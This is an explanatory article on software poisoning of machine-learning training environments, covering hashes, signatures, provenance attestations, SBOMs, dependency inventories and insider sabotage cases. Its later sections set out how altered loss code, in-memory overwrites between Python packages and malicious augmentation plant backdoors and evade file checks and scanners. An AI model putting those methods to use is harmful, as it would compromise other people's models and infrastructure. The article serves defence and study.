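# Software poisoning of machine learning training environments: code, binary packages and containers

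## What software poisoning is and how software can be verified

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Another program, the training code, sets the parameters by working through example data and adjusting them a little after each batch. The resulting model depends on the data and on all the software that runs during training. Software poisoning is the malicious alteration of that software.

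Stokes, England and Kane (2021) of Microsoft Research named this attack software poisoning in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They defined it as an attack that "maliciously alters one or more software components used to train a model". The components include source code, packages and containers, into which an attacker might put a bug that is hard to discover, malware, or a backdoor into the infrastructure. By "backdoor" they meant a way into the machines. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input has a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger.

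"Software poisoning" is not a standard term, so a defender who searches for guidance under that name alone will miss much of it. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) uses "malicious code poisoning" for much the same thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no separate heading for software poisoning. It lists "source code control" as a capability an attacker may have, with the random number generator and third-party libraries as examples, and it classes malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as model poisoning. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, covers the subject in its ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques under *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, which groups AI software with hardware, data and the model itself.

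### Data, software and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples and leaves the software alone. In the classic case, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, BadNets (2017) added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to a chosen class. The classifier learned the association and afterwards put any image with the patch into that class. Newer attacks target language models, and the poisoned examples can be unrelated to the task under attack. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, none of them about web scraping. When asked for web-scraping code in Python, the model then imported a package called "bs5" instead of the genuine "bs4", with a success rate of 98%. If an attacker had published malware under the name "bs5", anyone who installed that package to run the code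 would have installed the malware.

Model poisoning changes a model's parameters or structure directly. For instance, an attacker can publish a poisoned variant of an existing open model and wait for others to download it. MITRE ATLAS lists this technique as *Publish Poisoned Models*. Many teams fine-tune a downloaded model, meaning they train it further on their own data, but this does not reliably remove the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning.

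Software poisoning works even when the data and the starting parameters are clean. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the code that comes with a downloaded language model. While the victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the code searches for rare, random-looking strings, which is how passwords and access keys usually look. It also builds in a trigger that the attacker can later use to extract those strings from the model.

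An attacker who controls the training code has far more freedom than one who controls data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions for data poisoning: the attacker contributes a small set of examples and cannot change the model's architecture, the training algorithm or its settings. If the examples are themselves programs, they must still compile, behave as the originals did, and carry a trigger that is rare in natural code, or the people who curate the data may catch them. These limits don't apply to someone who can alter the training code, because that code processes every example after curation and writes the model's parameters. Inspecting the dataset therefore doesn't protect against this attack.

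### A compromised model and a compromised machine

Altered training software can compromise the model, the machine that trains it, or both. A compromised model may make errors the attacker wants, carry a backdoor or leak its training data. Code on the training machine runs with the permissions of the account that started it, and that account can often read access keys for cloud storage, code repositories and package publishing. An attacker may only copy those keys and leave the model unchanged.

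This second harm can occur before training begins, while a malicious package is being installed. Python's standard installer, pip, by default runs arbitrary code from some of the packages it installs, as pip's *Secure installs* warns. Attackers can also use stolen credentials to alter other software. SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chain security, gives the example of the Codecov incident, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file in the storage from which Codecov's users downloaded it directly. The incident was not specific to machine learning, but a training environment that downloads tools in the same way is open to the same attack.

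NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but anyone protecting a training environment has to consider both kinds of attack, because a single altered package may do both kinds of harm and leave traces in different places. For example, tests of the model may reveal a backdoor but will not reveal that a package sent the team's cloud keys to an outsider.

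### The software in a single training run

Suppose a team trains an image classifier on a rented server with graphics processors. The server runs an operating system and a driver for the graphics processors. On top of these, the team runs a container, an isolated program with its own file system. The container is started from a container image, which holds system libraries, a Python interpreter and often a machine-learning framework. Somebody outside the team usually built most of that image.

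Inside the container, pip fetches packages from a package index, normally PyPI, the public index for Python. The team may request only PyTorch, a framework that does the calculations of training, and OpenCV, a library for processing images. Each needs other packages, called dependencies, and some of those have their own dependencies, so pip also fetches packages that nobody requested by name. Much of the fetched software is unreadable because packages like PyTorch and OpenCV have a layer of Python on top of binary libraries, which consist of compiled machine code.

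Then the team starts its own training code, which is often the shortest part. It calls OpenCV to turn each image file into an array of numbers and passes the arrays to PyTorch in batches. PyTorch computes the model's predictions, measures how wrong they are and adjusts the parameters. After many passes over the data, the training code writes the parameters to a file, which is the model.

Stokes and colleagues divide the software along similar lines: text-based code in languages such as Python, Java or C#; binary packages that prepare the data (OpenCV is their example) or do the training; and containers. (In the conference version of the paper, Stokes and colleagues name NuGet beside Docker as a container. NuGet is in fact the package system for C# and its relatives.)

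They conclude that a defender has to protect all of it, and the way Python works supports this conclusion. An ordinary Python process does not isolate packages from one another. Once the training code has imported a package, the code in that package can read and replace the functions and data of the others, so an altered image decoder can reach the model's parameters even though it only needs to decode images. An altered container image can replace the Python interpreter itself before the team's code loads. A team also cannot count on upstream projects to notice poisoned code. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* summarises earlier research showing that popular machine-learning repositories, including FastAI, Fairseq and Hugging Face, often relied on basic tests, such as checking whether an output has the right shape. Poisoned training code can easily pass such a test.

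### Hashes and signatures

Reading all this software before every run is out of the question. What a defender can do cheaply is check that it is the same software as before, or the same that a known publisher released. Both checks rest on the cryptographic hash: a short value of fixed length, also called a digest, which anyone can compute from a file. The function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the file holds one word or a whole container image. Here are the digests of two text files that differ in a single character:

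| Contents of the file | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The same contents always produce the same digest, and even the smallest change produces a digest that looks unrelated. Different files with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. To find a different file that matches a given SHA-256 digest, an attacker would have to try about 2<sup>256</sup> files. An attacker who could choose both files would still need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

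A developer who has settled on version 1.2 of a package writes that version and its SHA-256 digest into a requirements file, which here serves as a lock file, a list of exactly what to install. On the training machine, pip downloads the package, computes its digest and compares it with the one on the list. If somebody has changed even one character of the package since the developer recorded the digest, the two digests differ and pip stops the installation with an error that begins "THESE PACKAGES DO NOT MATCH THE HASHES" (Faultline, *pip hash-checking mode failure*). This protection is optional, and without it pip does not check for remote tampering.

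A digest check protects against tampering only if the defender already has the expected digest and that digest predates the attack. PyPI supplies a digest with each download link, and pip uses it to detect files damaged in transit. This digest does not protect against tampering, because an attacker who can replace the file on the server may also be able to replace the digest. A developer who downloads a poisoned package and records its digest has pinned the poisoned version, and every later check will accept it.

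A digital signature helps a recipient decide whether to trust a digest from somebody else. The publisher computes the signature from the file's digest and a private key, and only that key can produce it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with the private key and for this exact file. In the check that Stokes and colleagues describe, the recipient first verifies the signature, then confirms that the signed digests match the contents. A certificate usually ties the public key to a name, so the recipient also has to trust whoever issued the certificate.

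A matching hash proves that two files are identical, and a valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed the file. Neither proves that the software is harmless. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, a valid signature shows that someone had access to an identity while the package was being built, and users must still decide whether to trust that identity. Attackers broke into the build platform of the software company SolarWinds, according to SLSA, and planted a program that inserted malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key, so the signature was valid. Malicious releases through a genuine publisher's channel, as in the package compromises of 2026, present the same difficulty.

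Stokes and colleagues write that if cryptographic hashes have authenticated the datasets, the software and the model, "the system's integrity is assured". This is true only in the narrow sense that nothing has changed since the creators signed it. In their threat model, they assume that the operating systems, certificate authorities and hash functions are secure, but they also acknowledge that unknown individuals frequently update packages and their dependencies. If one of those individuals signs something malicious, every check will still succeed.

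### Provenance and attestations

Hashes and signatures also don't establish how a file was built. The archive that pip downloads is a separate file, built by a person or an automated system from source code in a public repository. Willison points out in *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that, without further evidence, nothing guarantees that the archive and the source correspond. An attacker exploited this gap in the event-stream incident, another of SLSA's examples, by publishing a malicious binary version of a small dependency without making a matching change to the source. A reviewer of the source would therefore have found nothing wrong.

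Provenance is the record that fills this gap: where a component came from and what went into it. An attestation puts such a record into a form that a program can check. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines it as an authenticated statement about one or more pieces of software, and treats it as a generalisation of signing. A bare signature covers only the file or its hash. An attestation can add, for instance, that a named build system made the file with this digest from a particular version of the source. (Remote attestation is something else: there the hardware issues a signed measurement of the software that a machine has loaded.)

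PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations in November 2024 and accepts two types. A publish attestation identifies the account or automated workflow that uploaded the package. SLSA provenance links the package to its source code and build system, as deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* explains. A publish attestation guards against changes after the build, for example on the index or a mirror, and lets users notice when a project's releases suddenly come from a different identity. It does not show whether someone tampered with the package before the build. PyPI notes that attestations that can show this need specialised build processes and are rarer.

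The same idea extends from a single package to a whole model. Stokes and colleagues describe provenance as a graph linking a model to its datasets, its software and any earlier model it started from. Their proposed system, VAMP, stores those links in signed records. The graph needs to cover dependencies too, because SLSA rates each piece of software separately from its dependencies. Good evidence about PyTorch therefore doesn't verify any of the other packages that pip installs with it.

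## Listing what a training run executes and who can change it

Evidence about a piece of software helps a team only if the team knows it runs that software. The team therefore first needs to list everything that executes during training, and the people and services that can change each item. A requirements file is a start, but it often names only the packages that someone on the team asked for.

### The example and its inventory

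The example from here on is the image classifier described above, with a few added details. The rented server runs Linux, the container runs in Docker, and OpenCV also resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before PyTorch trains on it. GitHub Actions, a service that runs build steps automatically, builds the container image. It starts from the official Python image on Docker Hub, a public registry (a server that stores container images), installs the packages with pip and copies in the team's code. It then uploads the image to the team's private registry, and the rented server downloads it.

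The team also has a smaller C# pipeline that uses ML.NET, Microsoft's machine-learning framework, to train decision trees on a table of sales records. Its packages come from NuGet, and it runs on a second server without a container.

| Layer | Image classifier | C# pipeline | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own code | Training script, settings, instructions for building the image | C# program and project file | Team members; outsiders whose changes they accept; administrators of the code host and the servers |
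| Frameworks | PyTorch, OpenCV | Microsoft.ML, Microsoft.ML.FastTree | Each project's maintainers; contributors whose changes they accept; PyPI or NuGet |
| Transitive dependencies | NumPy, fsspec, networkx and others | Newtonsoft.Json and others | The maintainers of every one of these packages; PyPI or NuGet |
| Binary libraries | Compiled parts of PyTorch and OpenCV, image and video decoders, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries | ML.NET's compiled maths routines | Whoever compiles each package; the authors of the libraries bundled in it |
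| Container | Official Python image with its Debian Linux packages | None | The image's publisher; Debian; Docker Hub; anyone who can upload to the team's registry |
| Driver and runtime | Python interpreter, Docker, graphics driver, Linux kernel | .NET runtime, operating system | The suppliers; server administrators; the hosting company |
| Build system | GitHub Actions and the add-ons in the team's build instructions | The machine that compiles the C# program | Anyone who can edit the build instructions; the add-ons' authors; the service's operator |

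Each row stands for several entries, or hundreds in some environments. The entry for OpenCV, for example, would list the package's name (opencv-python-headless, the variant for servers without a display), its exact version, the address it came from, the SHA-256 digest of the downloaded file and the name of the team member who approved it.

### Filling in the rows

The team should build the inventory from the finished environment, because that is what will run. The version-control system lists the team's own committed code, but the inventory should also include any uncommitted notebooks and shared-drive scripts that people use to start training, and any code that comes with a downloaded model. Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, has a `trust_remote_code` setting that lets its library fetch and run such code. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) note in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine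 Learning Frameworks* that developers often leave this setting on permanently.

For packages, `pip inspect` lists everything pip can find in a Python environment, and `dotnet list package --include-transitive` does the same for a C# project. Neither command shows what is inside the packages. For example, pip lists OpenCV as a single item, although its compiled files include JPEG and PNG decoders and a separate video library, each with its own authors. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) traced serious vulnerabilities in the training framework TensorFlow to bundled components such as libjpeg, SQLite and curl. Those flaws were accidental, but an attacker could plant deliberate ones in the same components. `cv2.getBuildInformation()` summarizes what OpenCV was compiled with, and Linux can show which library files a running process has loaded. Any loaded file that doesn't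 belong to a listed package should be investigated.

Some code runs without anyone calling it. Each time Python starts, it reads certain files in its package directory and can execute instructions in them. An environment variable can also make Linux load an extra library before all the others. An inventory that lists only packages will omit both, so the team should record start-up files and environment variables with the container.

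The container image doesn't include the graphics driver. When Docker starts the container, NVIDIA's container software makes the server's driver libraries available inside it, so two servers can run the same image, with the same digest, and still execute different code. The team has to list the driver, the kernel and Docker separately for each server.

The build system is easy to overlook because it runs before training starts. It handles both the source code and the compiled software, so a change there can affect every layer above the driver. Gao and colleagues cite 2024 reports that attackers could have injected malicious code into PyTorch by exploiting the machines that run its automated builds on GitHub.

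A training environment's list of its own software is only as reliable as the environment, since an altered container could contain an altered pip. A safer method is to unpack the image on another machine, without starting it, and read its files there.

### Who can change each item

The people in the table's last column have very different powers. An outside contributor to PyTorch can only propose changes for a maintainer to accept or reject. A maintainer with publishing rights can release a file that doesn't match the public source. The operator of a package index, or an intruder who gains the operator's access, can replace a file without any maintainer's involvement. A build service can alter its output without changing the source, and a registry can attach a familiar tag to a different image. Anyone who steals the credentials for one of these roles gets the same powers.

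An insider with administrator rights on the training server can change nearly everything in the table, including the installed PyTorch files. The team can reduce this risk by removing rights that people don't need. It can't restrict PyTorch's maintainers in this way, and can only decide which of their releases to accept and check that it received the right file.

The names in the column should come from the actual lists of accounts and permissions. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条, describes a criminal case in Beijing that shows why. In July and August 2024, a company told one department to move its data off a server cluster because the department would lose the right to use it. On 3 September, an engineer from that department logged in with his old user name and password and used the highest administrator privileges to delete another department's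 files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, when 89 terabytes had gone, including training material and models the company had developed. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. With those privileges he could just as easily have altered the files instead, and a list based on the company's announcements would not have included him.

A stranger can also gain control of a name. Gao and colleagues describe a weakness found at Hugging Face in 2023 that let attackers re-register names previously used by legitimate models. Software that still loaded a model by its old name would then receive the attacker's version. This is one reason to record a digest beside every name.

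### How many dependencies there are

Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models, against 14 for requests, a popular Python package for fetching web pages. They don't explain how they counted, but they say requests has 14 "even at the development time", which suggests that the counts include packages needed only by developers. An ordinary installation of requests brings in four other packages, and one of transformers brings in far fewer than 305, so 305 is better read as an upper limit than as the size of a typical environment.

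The difference between machine learning and other software looks more dependable than either number. Gao and colleagues counted dependencies for the PyPI packages of 50 popular machine-learning projects and 50 popular Linux projects. The machine-learning packages had many more, and no package from the Linux group had over 150. Every extra dependency adds maintainers to the last column of the inventory. It also adds code that can interfere with the rest, as Gao and colleagues demonstrate in the same paper.

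### How much attention projects pay to the problem

Gao and colleagues examined how closely deep-learning projects watch their own dependencies. They searched 549,635 issues (public reports or requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular projects under GitHub's deep-learning topic, as of 31 October 2024. They looked for any mention of established safeguards against supply-chain attacks, such as fixing package versions or isolating code. An older language model, GPT-3.5, first marked everything that might be relevant, and GPT-4 then classified each marked item by the safeguards it discussed.

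To measure the method's errors, two security researchers read 200 pull requests, 50 of which they both judged. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Measured against their judgements, the method found 97.8% of the relevant items (its recall), and 78.9% of the items it found were relevant (its precision).

The recall figure of 97.8% is less reliable than it looks. It is possible only if the sample contained at least 45 relevant items, but 200 pull requests picked at random from all these projects should contain fewer than ten. The researchers most likely picked from items GPT-3.5 had already marked. If so, the figure leaves out anything GPT-3.5 missed, and the true number of security discussions could be higher.

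Even so, the shares are small. PyTorch and OpenCV, the two frameworks in the image classifier's inventory, rank 38th and 40th among the 50 projects:

| Project | Issues and pull requests | Share that discuss a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI-For-Beginners (highest of the 50) | 279 | 13.98% |
| transformers | 28,867 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1.40% |
| OpenCV | 24,735 | 1.31% |
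| Keras | 18,293 | 0.87% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the basic frameworks lag behind the applications people build on them. Version pinning was the most widespread topic, with at least ten relevant discussions in 21 of the 50 projects. The researchers read such discussions themselves and found that most participants wanted stable, repeatable results and weren't thinking about attackers. Only six projects had at least ten discussions about isolating code, and only two had that many about a formal process for vetting components.

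In most of the projects, maintainers merged about 75–90% of the security-related pull requests they closed, but PyTorch merged only 64% (737 of 1,148). Two of those PyTorch rejected would have made fsspec and networkx optional to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. A maintainer saw little value in dropping fsspec because it is small and many users need it. That is a reasonable view for a framework with many kinds of user, but a team that trains a simple classifier is left with two more packages in its inventory.

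Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 302,033 issues and pull requests from 50 popular Linux projects and found a similar spread of percentages. They take this as a sign that machine-learning developers are neither more nor less careful than others, although their software offers attackers more. The comparison relies on plotted distributions, without a statistical test. They also acknowledge that public discussion is an imperfect measure of practice, because a project may handle security in private or through rules that nobody needs to debate. The safest conclusion for a defender is that a framework's popularity alone is no evidence that anyone has vetted its dependencies.

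### The ByteDance case

In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Much of the later writing about the case comes from rumour or one side of a dispute, so this account starts with what the company confirmed.

ByteDance said on 19 October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a research project in its commercial technology team, as Chen (2024) reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Stories on social media had put the damage at tens of millions of dollars and the disrupted cluster at more than 8,000 graphics processors. The company called these stories exaggerated and denied any effect on its commercial projects, online services or large language models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*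 (2026), an internal notice of 5 November said that the intern had written and altered code to attack training jobs in June and July 2024, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources.

The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology, as TechNode reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Some coverage, including The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), described the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which conflicts with ByteDance's statement. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* (2024) lists another rumour, that the intern had used malware connected with Hugging Face. The company's statement did not confirm this.

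The first court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), which also reports that the two sides disagree about what happened. In a podcast the day before, the former intern admitted stopping or stalling another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, using a program that GPT helped him write, but denied doing this to gain computing power.

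Former colleagues allege much larger disruption in a document that three of them have signed by name. They say it lasted four months and affected two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. By their account, a team member investigating a fault on 30 July 2024 found altered PyTorch code in one machine's Docker environment. The changes affected the DataLoader, which feeds training examples to the model, and login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owner had used the machine. The next day, they say, the team found files in the intern's personal directory that interfered with the handling of gradients, the values that determine how training adjusts the model's parameters. 凤凰网 checked the three witnesses' backgrounds but reports no independent examination of the logs or code. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had answered the new claims when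 the article appeared.

All sides agree that a person with legitimate access interfered with other people's training. That he altered PyTorch itself is only alleged, but any insider with enough access could do what the document describes. The changes would have been in PyTorch's installed files on one machine, so a reviewer of the team's own repository would not have seen them. The colleagues say they spent months re-running jobs because the faults were intermittent and they could not tell whether hardware, data, settings or code was to blame. Comparing the installed files with the digests of the official release would have exposed such a change quickly.

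### Software bills of materials

A team can record its inventory in an existing format, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains. An SBOM typically includes an identifier for each component, cryptographic hashes, licences and the dependencies between components, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Scanning tools can produce one from a container image within minutes. If a version of fsspec is later found to be malicious, a team that kept an SBOM for every run can search them to find which models it trained with that version.

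Governments are still settling what such a list should include. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from more than ten other countries updated the general requirements in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026. CISA had said since 2023 that SBOMs for AI should cover models and their dependencies, including data (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the G7's first guidance on SBOMs for AI, which lists AI elements to add to an ordinary SBOM. For the image classifier, these elements would include the model that training started from, some properties of the training and the origin of the photographs.

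The G7 guidance is voluntary. CISA called its elements "not exhaustive or mandatory", CyberScoop reported, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A team therefore can't assume that a supplier will provide an SBOM for a model or framework, or that two suppliers' SBOMs will cover the same things.

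An SBOM can also omit software that an attacker could poison. Many scanners rely on each package's own metadata, so they find OpenCV but may miss the decoders inside it. PEP 770, a Python standard accepted in 2025, lets a package include an SBOM of its bundled libraries, but the package's builder has to add it. A scan of the image also leaves out the server's driver and kernel, and usually the build system.

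An SBOM can also miss changes made after installation. If somebody edits PyTorch's DataLoader inside a container, as the ByteDance document alleges happened, a scanner that reads package descriptions will still report the official name and version. The edit would change only the hashes of individual installed files, which many SBOMs don't include. An SBOM also doesn't list who can log in to the server, publish a package or edit the build instructions. The team has to keep that column of the inventory itself and update it whenever someone joins, leaves or changes role.

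## How altered training code changes a model

An edit to one installed file can plant a backdoor in a model even if every training example is clean. For each batch of examples, the training code calculates a single number, the loss, that measures the model's errors. The framework's optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. Someone who changes how the code calculates the loss can therefore teach the model something that isn't in the dataset.

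### Blind backdoors

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by altering the code that calculates the loss and leaving the rest, including the optimiser, unchanged. In their threat model, the attacker gets a malicious change into a code project but cannot observe the code after that. The attacker knows the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data, but never sees the training examples, the training settings or the finished model. An outsider who slips a change into a popular open-source library, without knowing which teams will train with it, would be in this position.

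On each batch, the altered code first calculates the ordinary loss. It then copies images from the batch in memory, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the label the attacker wants. It calculates a second loss on these copies and returns a weighted sum:

total loss = α<sub>0</sub> × main-task loss + α<sub>1</sub> × backdoor loss

As the optimiser lowers the total, the model learns both tasks. An optional third term trains the model to look normal to backdoor detectors.

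If an attacker put such a change into the PyTorch installation used to train the image classifier, the copies of photographs with the trigger added would exist only in memory while PyTorch processed that batch. Checking the photographs on disk would therefore reveal nothing. An accuracy test would also give a normal result, because the test photographs don't contain the trigger.

### Why the code sets the weights during training

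The two tasks conflict. For a photograph of a dog with the trigger on it, the correct output is "dog" for the main task and the attacker's label for the backdoor task. Too much weight on the backdoor loss makes the model worse at the main task, which the team may notice, and too little keeps the model from learning the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can try several loss weights and keep the best. A blind attacker can't test them this way, and the right loss weights depend on data and a model that this attacker never sees.

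Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solved this with an existing method for training one model on several tasks, the multiple gradient descent algorithm. For each task, their code calculates the gradient *g*, a list of numbers that gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter. It then looks for weights that are not negative, add up to 1 and make this quantity as small as possible:

‖ α<sub>0</sub> *g*<sub>main</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> *g*<sub>backdoor</sub> ‖<sup>2</sup>

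For example, a model with two parameters might have a main-task gradient of (3, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (0, 1). With equal weights, the sum is (1.5, 0.5), and a small training step lowers the main-task loss nine times as fast as the backdoor loss. The method chooses weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which make the sum (0.3, 0.9), so a small step lowers both losses at the same rate. The code can repeat this calculation during training, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the weights in advance.

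The experimental evidence for calculating the weights is weaker than the argument for it. In a test with two backdoors in one model, equal fixed weights gave 94.5% accuracy on the main task and 93–94% on the backdoors, compared with 96.0% and about 95% for calculated weights. (The paper reports a main-task gain of 3% or more, but the accuracies it lists differ by about 1.6 percentage points.) An attacker who guessed equal weights would therefore have done nearly as well in this test, but calculating the weights means a blind attacker doesn't have to rely on a good guess.

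### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used ResNet18, an image classifier that was small even by 2020 standards. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In cells with two figures, the first is for a model trained with clean code and the second is for the backdoored model.

| Task and model | Trigger and effect | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy | When the attack ran |
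|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern; answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% | Only late in training |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned ResNet18 | Nine-pixel pattern; "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% | Throughout |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned ResNet18 | Single pixel; "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% | Throughout |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned ResNet18 | Toy in the scene; "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% | Throughout |
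| Reading two-digit numbers, small image network | Two patterns; add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% (multiply) | Throughout |
| Counting faces, fine-tuned ResNet18 | Single pixel; identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% | Throughout |
| Judging film reviews, fine-tuned RoBERTa (a language model) | The name "Ed Wood"; always positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% | Throughout |

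Main-task accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points, so no team would have noticed the attack from that figure. The film-review backdoor is especially awkward for a defender because nobody has to tamper with the input later. Anyone who mentions the director's name sets it off. (The clean model's 53% presumably reflects the share of reviews that were positive anyway.)

The face-counting result calls for more caution because the altered code has to identify the people in each photograph to train the hidden task. It can do this with information stored with the image or with its own recognition program, but either is a much larger addition than code that draws a pattern on a copy of the image.

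The basic attack takes extra computing time and memory. Normal training makes one forward pass through the model for each batch, to get predictions, and one backward pass, to get gradients. The attack adds one forward pass and two backward passes to every batch it touches. An attacker can reduce this overhead by waiting until the loss has nearly stopped falling or by reusing weights. In one version for the film-review model, the code attacked only 10% of the batches and replaced half the examples in each. Main-task accuracy then ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

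Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubt that users would notice the slowdown, since training time varies with hardware and batch size and few frameworks publish reliable reference times. A team that runs the same job every week on the same server has a better chance of noticing. If a package update makes that job much slower or causes it to run out of memory, the team should find out why before using the model.

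Their altered version of transformers passed all the tests the library had at the time. Later attacks, such as the 2026 attack on language-model fine-tuning described earlier, target newer kinds of model.

### One Python package can overwrite another

An attacker can make such a change through any package that the training run imports, without editing PyTorch or the team's own script, because imported packages can reach one another in memory. Gao and colleagues explain that Python normally loads one copy of each package per process, and all the code in the process shares that copy. When Python imports a package, it runs the package's start-up file. That file can import PyTorch and assign a new value to one of PyTorch's names, and any code that later looks up the name in PyTorch gets the replacement. In the simplest example, a dependency changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0, and it could replace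 a function just as easily.

If the training code calls a function in a malicious package, that function can trace the chain of calls that led to it and change the local variables of the calling functions, even variables it did not receive as arguments. In older versions of Python, some of these changes required an undocumented function, which a scanner could search for by name. Since Python 3.13, released in 2024, ordinary assignments have been enough to make them, so searching for that name is no longer enough. The attacker can also write the code that makes these changes in C and publish only the compiled file.

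Conventional tools for detecting malicious packages often look for sensitive system calls, such as a request to start another program, or for unexpected network traffic. An overwrite produces neither, because it only changes values in the memory of a running process. Comparing PyTorch's installed files with the official digests doesn't reveal the change either, because the files on disk are unchanged.

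Gao and colleagues mostly demonstrate attacks on inference, the use of a finished model. Their examples are short illustrative programs, and they report no success rates for them. One replaces a model's prediction function so that a few pixels with secret values produce an answer the attacker chose. Another hides a model's parameters in the images the model generates, with about 24 kilobytes in each 256-by-256-pixel image. Others add instructions to a language model's input or disable a defence. The one example that changes preprocessing swaps the image-resizing method, which could also affect training.

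The overwriting mechanism works unchanged in training, which runs in the same kind of Python process. A malicious release of a small dependency such as fsspec could replace PyTorch's loss function, its DataLoader or its optimiser. The damage would also last longer. Removing the package gets rid of an overwritten prediction function, but the effect of an overwritten loss function remains in the model's parameters. The model then has the backdoor on every machine that runs it, including those that never had the package.

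A defender can't rely on the limits in the blind-backdoor threat model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that the altered loss code could not reach the optimiser because they wanted to show how little an attacker needs. But in Python, a malicious package can look for the optimiser in the caller's variables and change it as well.

Gao and colleagues recommend searching the source code of every direct and transitive dependency for code that writes to other packages' names or other functions' variables. They say packages rarely do this, so the search would produce few findings. But some profiling and acceleration tools do it for good reasons, so someone who understands machine learning has to judge each case. A check that runs inside the training process is less reliable, because the malicious package can overwrite the check or the digests it uses.

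### Data augmentation

Many teams apply random changes to their training images, such as flips, rotations or blurring, so that the model handles varied images better. This is called augmentation, and the code often comes from outside libraries. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests three attacks by someone who controls only that code and cannot see the model.

The simplest attack uses an ordinary image transformation as the trigger. The altered code rotates some training images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to a class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the trained model put every rotated test image into that class. Its accuracy on normal images was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack. A team can catch this version by comparing labels before and after augmentation, since rotating an image should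 never change its label. The comparison is less useful for CutMix, a standard technique that normally mixes the labels of two images along with the images themselves. With CutMix as the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The second version hides the backdoor in a generator, a separate model that produces new training images. Code review can't find it because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's parameters. Even in its best result on handwritten digits, where the trigger worked 99.7% of the time, accuracy on normal images fell from 99.3% to 83.3%, which any team would notice.

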